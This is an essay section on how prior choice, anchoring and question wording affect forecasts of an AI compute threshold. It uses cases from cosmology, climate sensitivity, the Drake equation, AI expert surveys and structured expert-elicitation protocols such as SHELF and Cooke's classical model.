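The early universe may have produced gravitational waves, whose strength cosmologists describe with the tensor-to-scalar ratio, r. Nobody has detected these waves, so r could be 0.01, a billionth or zero. *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses mν* (Hergt, Handley and colleagues, 2021) uses Planck satellite data to compare the standard model of cosmology, in which r is zero, with an extended model in which r can be anything up to 1.

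A Bayesian comparison scores each model by how probable it makes the observed data, averaged over all the values its prior allows. The Planck data fit well if r is below roughly 0.06 and badly if it is much higher. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 puts about 94% of its probability above 0.06, so the extended model's average is poor and the odds against it are about 20 to 1. A logarithmic prior from 10^-5 to 1 puts about three quarters of its probability below 0.06, and the odds are then about even. The same happened with neutrinos, very light particles whose individual masses nobody has measured. The odds against a model that lets the lightest neutrino's mass vary fell from 20 to 1 with a uniform prior to about 2 to 1 with a logarithmic one.

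Logarithmic priors need a lower endpoint above zero, and a common complaint is that any choice seems arbitrary. Hergt and colleagues found that lowering the endpoint for r from 10^-5 to 10^-10 barely changed the comparison. In a simplified version of their calculation, the same change raises the extended model's score from 76% to 88% of the standard model's. Values of r far below 0.06 all fit the data equally well, so including more of them hardly affects the average.

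This is reassuring only for comparing models, and only because a measurement limits r from above. The probability that r is above 10^-3, the level that several planned experiments aim to reach, still depends on the prior's lower endpoint. If the data simply exclude everything above 0.06, a logarithmic prior gives a 47% chance with the lower endpoint at 10^-5 and 20% with it at 10^-10. Hergt and colleagues warn that 95% upper limits on r shift with the endpoint too.

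An AI forecaster who wants to know whether T lies in the next few orders of magnitude is asking this kind of question, so the endpoint matters. Failed attempts also bound T only from below, so the upper anchor b is the doubtful endpoint.

### The order of the neutrino masses

Experiments have measured the differences between the squares of the three neutrino masses, which leaves two possible arrangements. The normal ordering has two light neutrinos and a much heavier third, while the inverted ordering has one light neutrino and two heavier ones of nearly equal mass. In *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy*, Simpson, Jimenez and colleagues (2017) reported odds of about 42 to 1 for the normal ordering. They combined an upper limit on the sum of the masses with a prior that treated all three masses on a logarithmic scale.

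Schwetz, Freese and colleagues replied in *Comment on "Strong Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy"* (2017) that nearly all of this evidence came from the prior. A logarithmic prior favors masses that differ by large factors, while the inverted ordering requires two of the three masses to be almost the same. Analyses that started from even odds had reached only 2 to 1 or 3 to 1 in favor of the normal ordering. Hergt and colleagues later put a logarithmic prior on the lightest mass alone, because the measured differences then fix the other two, and got odds of at most 3 to 2.

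The log-uniform prior has a density proportional to 1/m. The middle neutrino mass is about 0.0086 electronvolts (eV) in the normal ordering and about 0.05 eV in the inverted one, so the density at that mass is about six times as high in the normal ordering. The prior therefore favored the normal ordering, even though it looked neutral about the scale of each mass.

The same thing can happen with AI thresholds. Suppose a forecaster puts independent log-uniform priors on the computation needed to automate AI research and the computation needed for takeover, both between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP. The forecaster is then 90% sure that the two thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. Any estimate from these priors of how much warning the first event would give of the second would result from assuming independence.

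The measurements have since improved a great deal. *From Evidence to Evident* (Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes the proponents of the 2017 claim, uses an upper limit of 0.064 eV on the sum of the neutrino masses, from the DESI galaxy survey and Planck. The normal ordering requires a sum of at least 0.059 eV and the inverted ordering at least 0.099 eV. The odds for the normal ordering are now above 460 to 1 even with a deliberately conservative prior, and about 11,000 to 1 with logarithmic priors. Switching from a linear to a logarithmic scale still multiplies the odds by about ten, but the odds strongly favor the normal ordering under every prior the group tried.

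The analysis assumes the DESI limit is reliable, which it may not be. The curve fitted to the cosmological data peaks at a negative sum of neutrino masses, which is physically impossible and could indicate a problem with the data or the cosmological model. If dark energy changes over time, the conservative odds drop to a little over 40 to 1.

Laboratory evidence mostly agrees. The JUNO Collaboration (2026), in *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO and Indication of the Neutrino Mass Ordering*, combined its nuclear reactor data with accelerator results and favored the normal ordering at 2.1 sigma or more. Jin, Argüelles and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments*, excluded the inverted ordering at 3.3 sigma, or 3.9 with JUNO's data added. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery.

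Machado and Pinheiro (2026), in *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?*, are more cautious about the comparison between reactor and accelerator data. They find a preference of only 1.9 sigma, and the two most precise accelerator experiments point to opposite orderings. The normal ordering is probably correct, but the question is still open.

So the 2017 paper probably reached the right answer, though the data available then gave it little support. Jimenez and colleagues also argue that the new data support their logarithmic prior, which predicted them about 4,700 times better than the conservative linear prior did. The linear prior had put most of its probability on large masses that the data then excluded. This is evidence for using a logarithmic scale when a quantity could be very small, but the size of the ratio depends on the largest mass allowed. Doubling that limit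 from 0.5 to 1 eV raises the ratio to about 140,000.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. For years, many studies put a uniform prior on S and reported a substantial chance of extreme warming. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves criticised this practice in a paper that Curry (2011) discusses in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*. Most estimates published shortly before their paper gave S a significant chance of being very high, such as a more than 5% chance of exceeding 6°C. Annan and Hargreaves showed that such results depend strongly on the prior's upper limit. With priors they considered reasonable, the 95% limit for S was close to 4°C.

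The upper limit matters because sensitivity, S, is about 3.7/λ, where λ is the feedback, the extra heat that the planet sheds for each degree of warming, in watts per square metre per degree. If observations cannot rule out a feedback of zero, they allow arbitrarily high sensitivities, and a uniform prior without an upper limit then puts all of its probability on infinitely high values. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, note that researchers usually hid this problem by cutting the prior off, most often at 10°C, and that the choice of cutoff is hard to justify.

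To see the size of the effect, suppose observations give a feedback of 1.2 (a sensitivity of about 3°C) with a standard error of 0.5. The table shows the resulting chance that sensitivity is above 6°C.

| Prior spread evenly over | Upper limit of 10°C | Upper limit of 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 31% | 49% |
| Logarithm of sensitivity | 17% | 25% |
| Feedback | 8% | 10% |

The log-uniform prior depends less on the upper limit than the uniform prior does, but it still needs one, because without a limit both would put all their probability on infinitely high values. Annan and Hargreaves also try a half-Cauchy prior, which is nearly flat for small values of S and falls in proportion to 1/S² for large ones. It needs no upper limit, and in the invented example it gives 26%. Half of its initial probability lies above 5°C, so it does not make high sensitivities unlikely at the outset.

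They also found uniform priors in studies that never mentioned a prior but treated a measurement, plus or minus its known error, as a probability distribution for the true value. In their example, someone uses a stopwatch with an error of 0.25 seconds to time a stone dropped from the height of a man's head. The reading is 0.60 seconds, which is about right, but treating the error this way implies a 16% chance that the man is under 60 centimetres tall and a 16% chance that he is over 3.5 metres. The sensible solution is to start from what we know about men's heights, to which the stopwatch adds almost nothing, but we have no such knowledge of AI thresholds.

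Later assessments relied less on any one prior and more on combining kinds of evidence. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2 to 4.5°C. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, using physical understanding of feedbacks, the historical record and ancient climates. The prior still matters somewhat, and Dorheim, Mu and colleagues have measured how different priors on sensitivity widen the range of warming projected for the end of this century.

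Curry objected to Annan and Hargreaves because she thought scientists knew too little about climate sensitivity for any single distribution. She preferred methods that allow imprecise probabilities. The narrower range of 2021 suggests that her view was too pessimistic, although scientists needed more evidence to reach that range.

### Alien civilizations

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, N, by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and how long a civilization stays detectable. People usually put one best guess into each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this creates the paradox by treating very uncertain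 numbers as known.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied to give the chance of a civilization around each star. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting all nine to the middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none would be about 4×10^-44. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several low values together can make civilizations extremely rare.

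For the real equation, they first drew values at random from published estimates of each factor. This gave a 30% chance that N is below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They then chose their own distributions, using log-uniform priors for six factors, such as 100 to 10 billion years for the lifetime of a civilization. For the origin of life they used a lognormal distribution, with a median of one origin per suitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. These gave N a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. The chance that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

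The log-uniform priors had little to do with this result. Even with all six of these factors at their lowest values, N is still 10^-5 if life begins on every suitable planet. Being alone in the observable universe requires N below about 10^-10, so the 38% depends on the possibility that life is extraordinarily rare. A rough calculation gives a chance of about 10% if the standard deviation for the origin of life is 10 orders of magnitude instead of 50, and about 1% if it is 5.

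Sandberg and colleagues defend the large spread by pointing out that nobody knows how much suitable material a young planet has or how fast chemistry can turn it into life. They consider this spread conservative, and their generous median makes an empty universe harder to explain. But the argument for the wide spread relies on theoretical models of rare chemical events, and someone who trusted those models less could reasonably choose a narrower spread. The calculation also treats the factors as independent, though Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible links between them and found only modest effects.

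Their paper describes an earlier argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that depends even more on an endpoint. Tegmark spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the distance between civilizations. The observable universe is only six orders of magnitude wider than our galaxy, and the prior extends far beyond it. If we exclude neighbors within our galaxy and stop the prior at 10^33 metres, the nearest civilization has a 50% chance of lying within the observable universe. Stopping at 10^100 metres lowers that chance to 8%.

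Observations have not settled whether we are alone in the galaxy either. A search of 1,000 stars that found no civilization would raise the probability that we are alone only from 52% to 53%. The apparent absence of settlers from other stars would raise it from 52% to 99.6%, but only if civilizations would spread between stars and we would recognise the signs.

The most useful lesson for AI forecasting is to spread each uncertain factor over its plausible range rather than rely on a best guess alone. Multiplying a best guess for model size by a best guess for training data gives a single estimate of T that leaves out the uncertainty in both. Using the ranges shows how much lower or higher T could be.

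### When data can correct a prior

In all three fields, the choice of prior strongly affected the results while the data were weak, as it does for AI thresholds. In cosmology and climate science, better data then reduced this effect, because researchers could keep measuring the same quantity. For example, the upper limit on the sum of the neutrino masses fell from 1.8 eV in the early 2000s to 0.064 eV, and the choice of prior came to matter less.

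Failed attempts at an AI threshold provide much less information. If the largest known training run counts as a failure, that failure had an 82% chance under the log-uniform prior between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, and almost a 100% chance under the flat prior between the same anchors. The failure therefore favors the flat prior, which hardly anyone finds believable, by odds of about 1.2 to 1. Even failures of every attempt up to 10^39 FLOP would favor it by only about 5 to 1.

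Crossing the threshold would be far more informative. If T turned out to lie between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, this would favor the log-uniform prior by more than fifty trillion to one. But a government preparing for the event needs the estimate before then. Until then, forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how AI systems' abilities change with training compute, and judge how it bears on T.

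## Experiments on how anchors and question wording move estimates

When forecasters judge how indirect evidence bears on T, a number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect, and they call the number an anchor whether or not it is evidence. A forecaster may drift towards the size of the largest training run that fell short of T, which is evidence about T, or towards a number from a spinning wheel, which is not. Anchors a and b can therefore mislead because they are poor evidence, which is most of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about biological anchors, or because they distort judgement even when they are good evidence. The experiments are mainly about this second problem.

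### Numbers that carry no information

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in a group that got 10 and 45 in a group that got 65. A 55-point difference in the wheel's number thus moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% of that difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

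The participants had watched the wheel spin, so they should have ignored the number. This makes their error easy to measure, but it also means the experiment can't show how far an estimate should move when the number is a real bound. By the same measure, the log-uniform prior is more sensitive to the anchor than the participants were. Each extra order of magnitude on b moves its median by half an order of magnitude, or 50% of the change in b on a log scale. This is defensible if b is a proven bound and the forecaster knows nothing else. If somebody picked b casually, the forecast depends on a careless number even when the forecaster has no anchoring bias.

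Even absurd anchors affect estimates. In 1997 Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after the age of 140. The first group guessed on average that he died at about 50, and the second at about 67. He was actually 78. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that a number can affect people's estimates even if they don't compare it with the answer, as long as they pay enough attention to it. Warning people about the effect did not remove it, though it was smaller among those who knew more about the subject.

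Professional knowledge does not always prevent anchoring. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and business students tour a real house and value it, using information packs that differed only in the listing price. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference between listing prices, and the students' by 48%. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents denied it. Some of this movement may be reasonable, because a seller knows something about the house. Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used an anchor that carried no relevant information. They had German legal professionals throw loaded dice that always came to 3 or 9 and then choose a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who threw 3 gave about five months on average, compared with about eight for those who threw 9.

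### Bounds that are true

The largest replication is closer to the AI case because the anchors participants saw were true bounds. In Many Labs (Klein et al., 2014), more than 6,000 people in 36 samples estimated four quantities, including the distance from San Francisco to New York. Some first read that the distance is longer than 1,500 miles, and others that it is shorter than 6,000 miles. For all four quantities, people who read the low number gave much lower estimates than people who read the high one.

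This is the wrong direction, because a lower bound should never reduce a person's median and an upper bound should never raise it. If the two groups differed at all, the people who read the lower bound should have given the higher estimates.

One possible excuse for anchoring is that people expect a questioner to mention numbers close to the answer. That is often a fair assumption in ordinary conversation, and readers may also make it when an AI forecast opens with a figure in FLOP. But nobody chose the size of the largest known training run as a hint about T. If that run counts as a failure, it should push estimates of T up. A forecaster who settles on a value just above it because it was the last number they read is misusing a sound bound. The bound still rules out the same values, so the remedy is to work out its effect explicitly with the updating rules given earlier, rather than to hide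 it from the forecaster.

### Anchors that people make for themselves

Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little, with the ascending group starting from a smaller product.

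The error was a factor of 79 for one group and 18 for the other. Computation requirements are also products, so forecasters can make the same error, especially when they judge a total by feel after seeing one or two of its factors. They can avoid it by multiplying the factors on paper.

People make a similar error with events that can happen in several ways. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red than on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, with each marble put back after it was drawn. The seven draws have the better chance, 52%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the 10% and do not adjust far enough.

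The threshold T has this structure because it is the effort required by the easiest route. Suppose there are ten independent routes to some capability, and each has a 10% chance of working with less than 10^33 FLOP. The chance that T is below 10^33 FLOP is then 65%. Someone who considers the routes one at a time and finds each unlikely could easily give a much lower estimate.

### Ranges that miss too often

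An anchor such as b often comes from asking a forecaster for a value that T almost certainly won't exceed, and people are bad at choosing such values. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, ranges that should have held the true value 98% of the time missed it in about 30% of cases. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who ran one of the first such studies, collected 1,000 of these ranges and found 426 misses where there should have been about 20. When they showed people their results and let them try again, the misses fell by nearly half but were still about ten times too common.

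Tversky and Kahneman attributed overly narrow probability ranges to anchoring. They argued that when people state a value that the Dow-Jones average has only a 10% chance of exceeding, they start from their best guess and don't move up far enough. They tested this with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group estimated values that the true figure had a 10% chance of falling below or a 10% chance of exceeding. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds that the true figure was above or below each one. If the way of asking made no difference, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1.

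Neither group was well calibrated: their stated probabilities did not match how often events happened. The first group was overconfident, since events it put at 10% happened 24% of the time. The second group was much closer but somewhat too cautious, giving an average of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as their knowledge warranted, and that the error depended heavily on how the question was asked. Asking for a range in a single question gave the worst results. Asking separately for a low value and a high value helped, and also asking for a middle value helped further. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, that people stay too close to their best guess, doesn't easily account for the benefit of the middle value, because asking for one draws attention to that guess. More likely, each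 question makes people search their memory again. Elicitation protocols build on results like these.

The rate of misses matters a lot for a log-uniform prior once attempts have failed for long enough. Suppose a forecaster gives 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP as a 98% range, with 1% on each side. Taken at face value, this range gives T a 39% chance of lying in the next four orders of magnitude if attempts have failed up to 10^33, and a 95% chance if they have failed up to 10^39. If such ranges miss 30% of the time, with half the misses on each side, these chances fall to 28% and 48%. Nobody knows whether the 30% carries over from questions about distances and stock prices. But there is little reason to expect forecasters of an unprecedented threshold to do better, because they can't check their answers and improve, as people answering those questions can.

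### Tasks or occupations

Some of the best evidence on AI forecasts comes from surveys that assign different wordings at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when this will be true of every occupation. It told both groups to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

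The researchers' combined forecasts put machines that can do every occupation decades after machines that can do every task, even though an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the gap already existed in 2016, when researchers gave even odds of all tasks within 45 years and of all occupations within 122.

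| Survey year | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The versions also differ in ways other than the wording of the definition. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. They may have based their date on that hardest case. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or took the question to be about adoption after all.

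So the 69-year gap is not due only to the two words. But the cause hardly matters to someone who wants to use "the date AI experts expect" as an anchor, because the same group of experts gave both 2047 and 2116, and choosing between them moves an estimate more than most new evidence would. The gap is smaller for the 10% dates, which are 2027 and 2037.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the same survey, half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while answers in the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate and give both equal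 weight.

Tversky and Kahneman compared the same two procedures, but their explanation does not fit here. If people who give probabilities pull their answers towards even odds, they raise the low ones and lower the high ones. This flattens the curve but does not change the year at which it crosses 50%, so something else must have moved the crossing. The list of periods is one possible cause, since a respondent who reads "50 years" may take that to be a normal amount of time to wait.

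The question format can also affect whether opinion seems to have changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) follows 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, and whose combined date for machines that can do every task moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant among those who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but there was no sign of a change among those who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). The groups were small, so this contrast is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a shift of a decade as a real change in opinion.

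The wording of the survey's extinction questions made less difference. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was also 5% in another random group, whose question added "within the next 100 years". A third group, asked about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. One person couldn't consistently give the third question a higher probability than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Still, this twofold difference is small compared with the effect of the Forecasting Research Institute's change of format.

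### One in 15 million

In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the institute reported a survey of college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then asked people to state each risk as "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million.

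The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The median respondent in effect judged extinction less likely than the rarest example, a given baby becoming president. People weren't simply drifting to the middle of the scale, since the examples ran from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 4,500. Someone who says 5% has implicitly judged extinction to be 500,000 times likelier than a given baby becoming president. Most people have probably never made that comparison, and the percentage question didn't prompt them to.

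The two formats resemble the linear and logarithmic scales on which a forecaster can spread probability over T. A percentage scale has a hundred whole numbers for probabilities of 1% and above but fits all smaller probabilities between 0 and 1, while "1 in X" gives each order of magnitude its own range.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to the worry that asking for percentages inflates experts' estimates. A researcher who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers gave figures well above 10%, and it would be odd if their real estimates were also tiny. To Grace's knowledge, researchers have only once observed the "1 in X" effect, in which people give lower answers when asked for odds in that form. She adds that the lower answers might not be the better ones. AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give numbers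 similar to or somewhat higher than the rest, even though they have presumably come across other rare risks.

The first reply assumes that respondents have a definite number in mind and then misreport it. More troublingly, many may have no number until someone asks, and then build one from whatever the question supplies. Her last point is better, but people who already think AI is dangerous may also think about it most. The question remains open for experts. In the institute's own study, experts put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.38%, but both groups answered in percentages. An experiment could settle much of this by questioning AI researchers in one format or the other, with either rare or common examples.

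Comparisons between separate surveys can't replace such an experiment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event, choosing between ranges of probability, gave a median in the 40% to 60% range. Their question was adapted from one to which AI researchers had answered 5%. The ranges may have contributed to the difference, but so may the audience's choice to attend an event on the subject, the extra qualification in their question, and the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

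### Newer panels and language models

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts, and one of its first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even in the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the eight-hour jobs that freelance software engineers do. Because the list has no option for stagnation, it could raise respondents' idea of normal progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard accepts that a single version of the question cannot show who is right. Murphy said that the institute was testing other framings within the panel.

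A different problem with the question did lead to a correction. The question asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each scenario, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Forecasting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving her a 55% chance of winning. After criticism from Bouchard and in titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute changed its description of the result.

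The wording of a headline can matter as much as the wording of a question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. That date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen. If we treat the median answers as one person's beliefs and use the panel's figure of 75% by 2065, which is also conditional on agreement before 2100, the date with even odds overall is about 2057.

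*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) describes a test of 38 prompts on language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One prompt told the model not to let initial values or assumptions influence its prediction, and others warned it against round numbers or overconfidence. Most of the prompts made almost no difference to accuracy. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, and telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way made them less accurate. The researchers did not plant misleading numbers in the questions, so the test can't show how strongly the models anchor, and much more capable models have since replaced them. A developer who wants a language model to estimate T could repeat the wheel of fortune experiment on it thousands of times, with a different b in each prompt, and measure how far the answers move.

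## Structured protocols for eliciting a distribution from experts

Elicitation protocols are designed to limit these errors through the choice of experts and the order of the questions. The leading protocols differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and whether anyone tests them first.

### SHELF

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a set of templates and software for a workshop of about four to eight experts. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes each step. The organisers first collect the evidence in a dossier, so that the experts don't rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. The experts practise on another question and agree on an exact definition of the quantity. For an AI threshold, an exact definition would by itself remove some disagreement.

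Each expert then privately writes down a lower and an upper limit, such that a value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. If they would believe the report instead of suspecting a mistake, the range is too narrow. The facilitator asks for a median only after this check, and then for quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.

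Experts give their lower and upper limits first to weaken the anchoring effect of a best guess. The limits can act as anchors too, but they lie on opposite sides of the median, so O'Hagan expects their effects to roughly cancel. The expert also supplies the numbers, rather than the facilitator.

For an AI threshold, the pulls toward the lower and upper limits balance at a far lower value on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one. An expert who writes down exponents will probably think on the logarithmic scale. If that expert knows nothing beyond the limits, the form's layout alone may produce answers close to the log-uniform prior.

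SHELF also has a "roulette" version, in which experts place counters in about ten bins that cover the range. People tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are shown. O'Hagan asked training-course participants how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was one category and 10.4% when it was split into two. The sample was small, but the result fits older research. If each bin covers one order of magnitude, an expert's answers are therefore likely to fall somewhere between their real opinion and the log-uniform prior. SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or thirds instead.

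After the private round, the facilitator reveals all the answers and the experts discuss their reasons. They then agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion, and the facilitator fits a curve to those judgements. O'Hagan reports that groups have always agreed this way, although their members still hold different opinions.

Agreement among experts can make the resulting distribution too narrow. In a 2014 workshop, five experts agreed on a 20% chance that the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 in the UK would rise by more than 4% by 2035, though only one had privately put the chance below 25%. The group had reasons for its lower figure, but O'Hagan, who ran the workshop, regrets that the record doesn't include them.

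### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, tests experts instead of seeking agreement among them. Besides estimating the quantity of interest, experts answer seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), which compares protocols for healthcare decisions, lists asking for the upper and lower values first as a guard against bias in this model and the others it compares.

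The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well the results on the seeds fit these figures. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each interval, p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares and N is the number of seeds, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

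2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The truth falls outside expert A's 90% range twice and outside expert B's four times. The sum is 0.044 for A and 0.311 for B, which gives calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.10.

The information score is higher for narrower answers. It is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where pᵢ is the expert's probability for interval i and rᵢ is the probability under a background distribution. The user supplies the background distribution (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*), which in practice is uniform or log-uniform over a range slightly wider than the experts' answers. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.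 In the most common version, the information score is specific to each question.

The table shows what happens when A and B estimate T and the background runs from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for T | 10^25, 10^31, 10^39 | 10^29, 10^31, 10^33 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information against a log-uniform background | 0.13 | 1.15 |
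| Resulting weight | 48% | 52% |
| Information against a uniform background | 17.6 | 23.4 |
| Resulting weight | 86% | 14% |

Against a log-uniform background, B's answer is almost nine times as informative as A's, which makes up for B's poor calibration. Against a uniform background, both answers look extremely informative because nearly all their probability is far below 10^43, so the weights depend on calibration. If the truth had fallen outside B's range six times, three on each side, B's calibration score would drop to 0.002 and B would get 2% of the weight even against the log-uniform background.

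The background also determines the shape of the distribution between the percentiles. The combined distribution, a weighted average of the two, gives T a 21% chance of exceeding 10^33 with the log-uniform background and 44% with the uniform one. The experts gave the same answers in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of background.

An expert who believes the log-uniform prior would answer 10^24, 10^33 and 10^42. That answer has an information score of zero against a log-uniform background, so the model gives the expert no weight, however good their calibration. But if nobody knows anything beyond the anchors, it may be the best answer on the panel, and all the weight goes to more confident colleagues.

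O'Hagan also objects that people can't reliably judge a 95th percentile. He asked course participants how long a taxi to Heathrow might take. Their first limit averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a time they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. SHELF therefore uses the limits only to get experts thinking about the whole range, and fits its curves to the quartiles.

### IDEA and Delphi

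Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, keeps experts apart and anonymous. They answer, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. This prevents a senior or forceful person from dominating, but it limits how much the experts learn from each other. In the version that the European Food Safety Authority recommends, experts give limits, median and quartiles in the same order as in SHELF. The first use of this version failed because the experts had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions.

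IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a Delphi study with two rounds and a discussion between them. In the version used in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), each expert studies the material alone and gives a first estimate with written reasons. The group discusses where the answers differ, and each expert then gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. The discussion should clear up ambiguous wording and let the experts share evidence, but they don't have to agree.

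In the IDEA protocol, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. They again give the limits before the central value. Because they choose their own confidence level, they don't have to work out a range that matches a preset level such as 90%.

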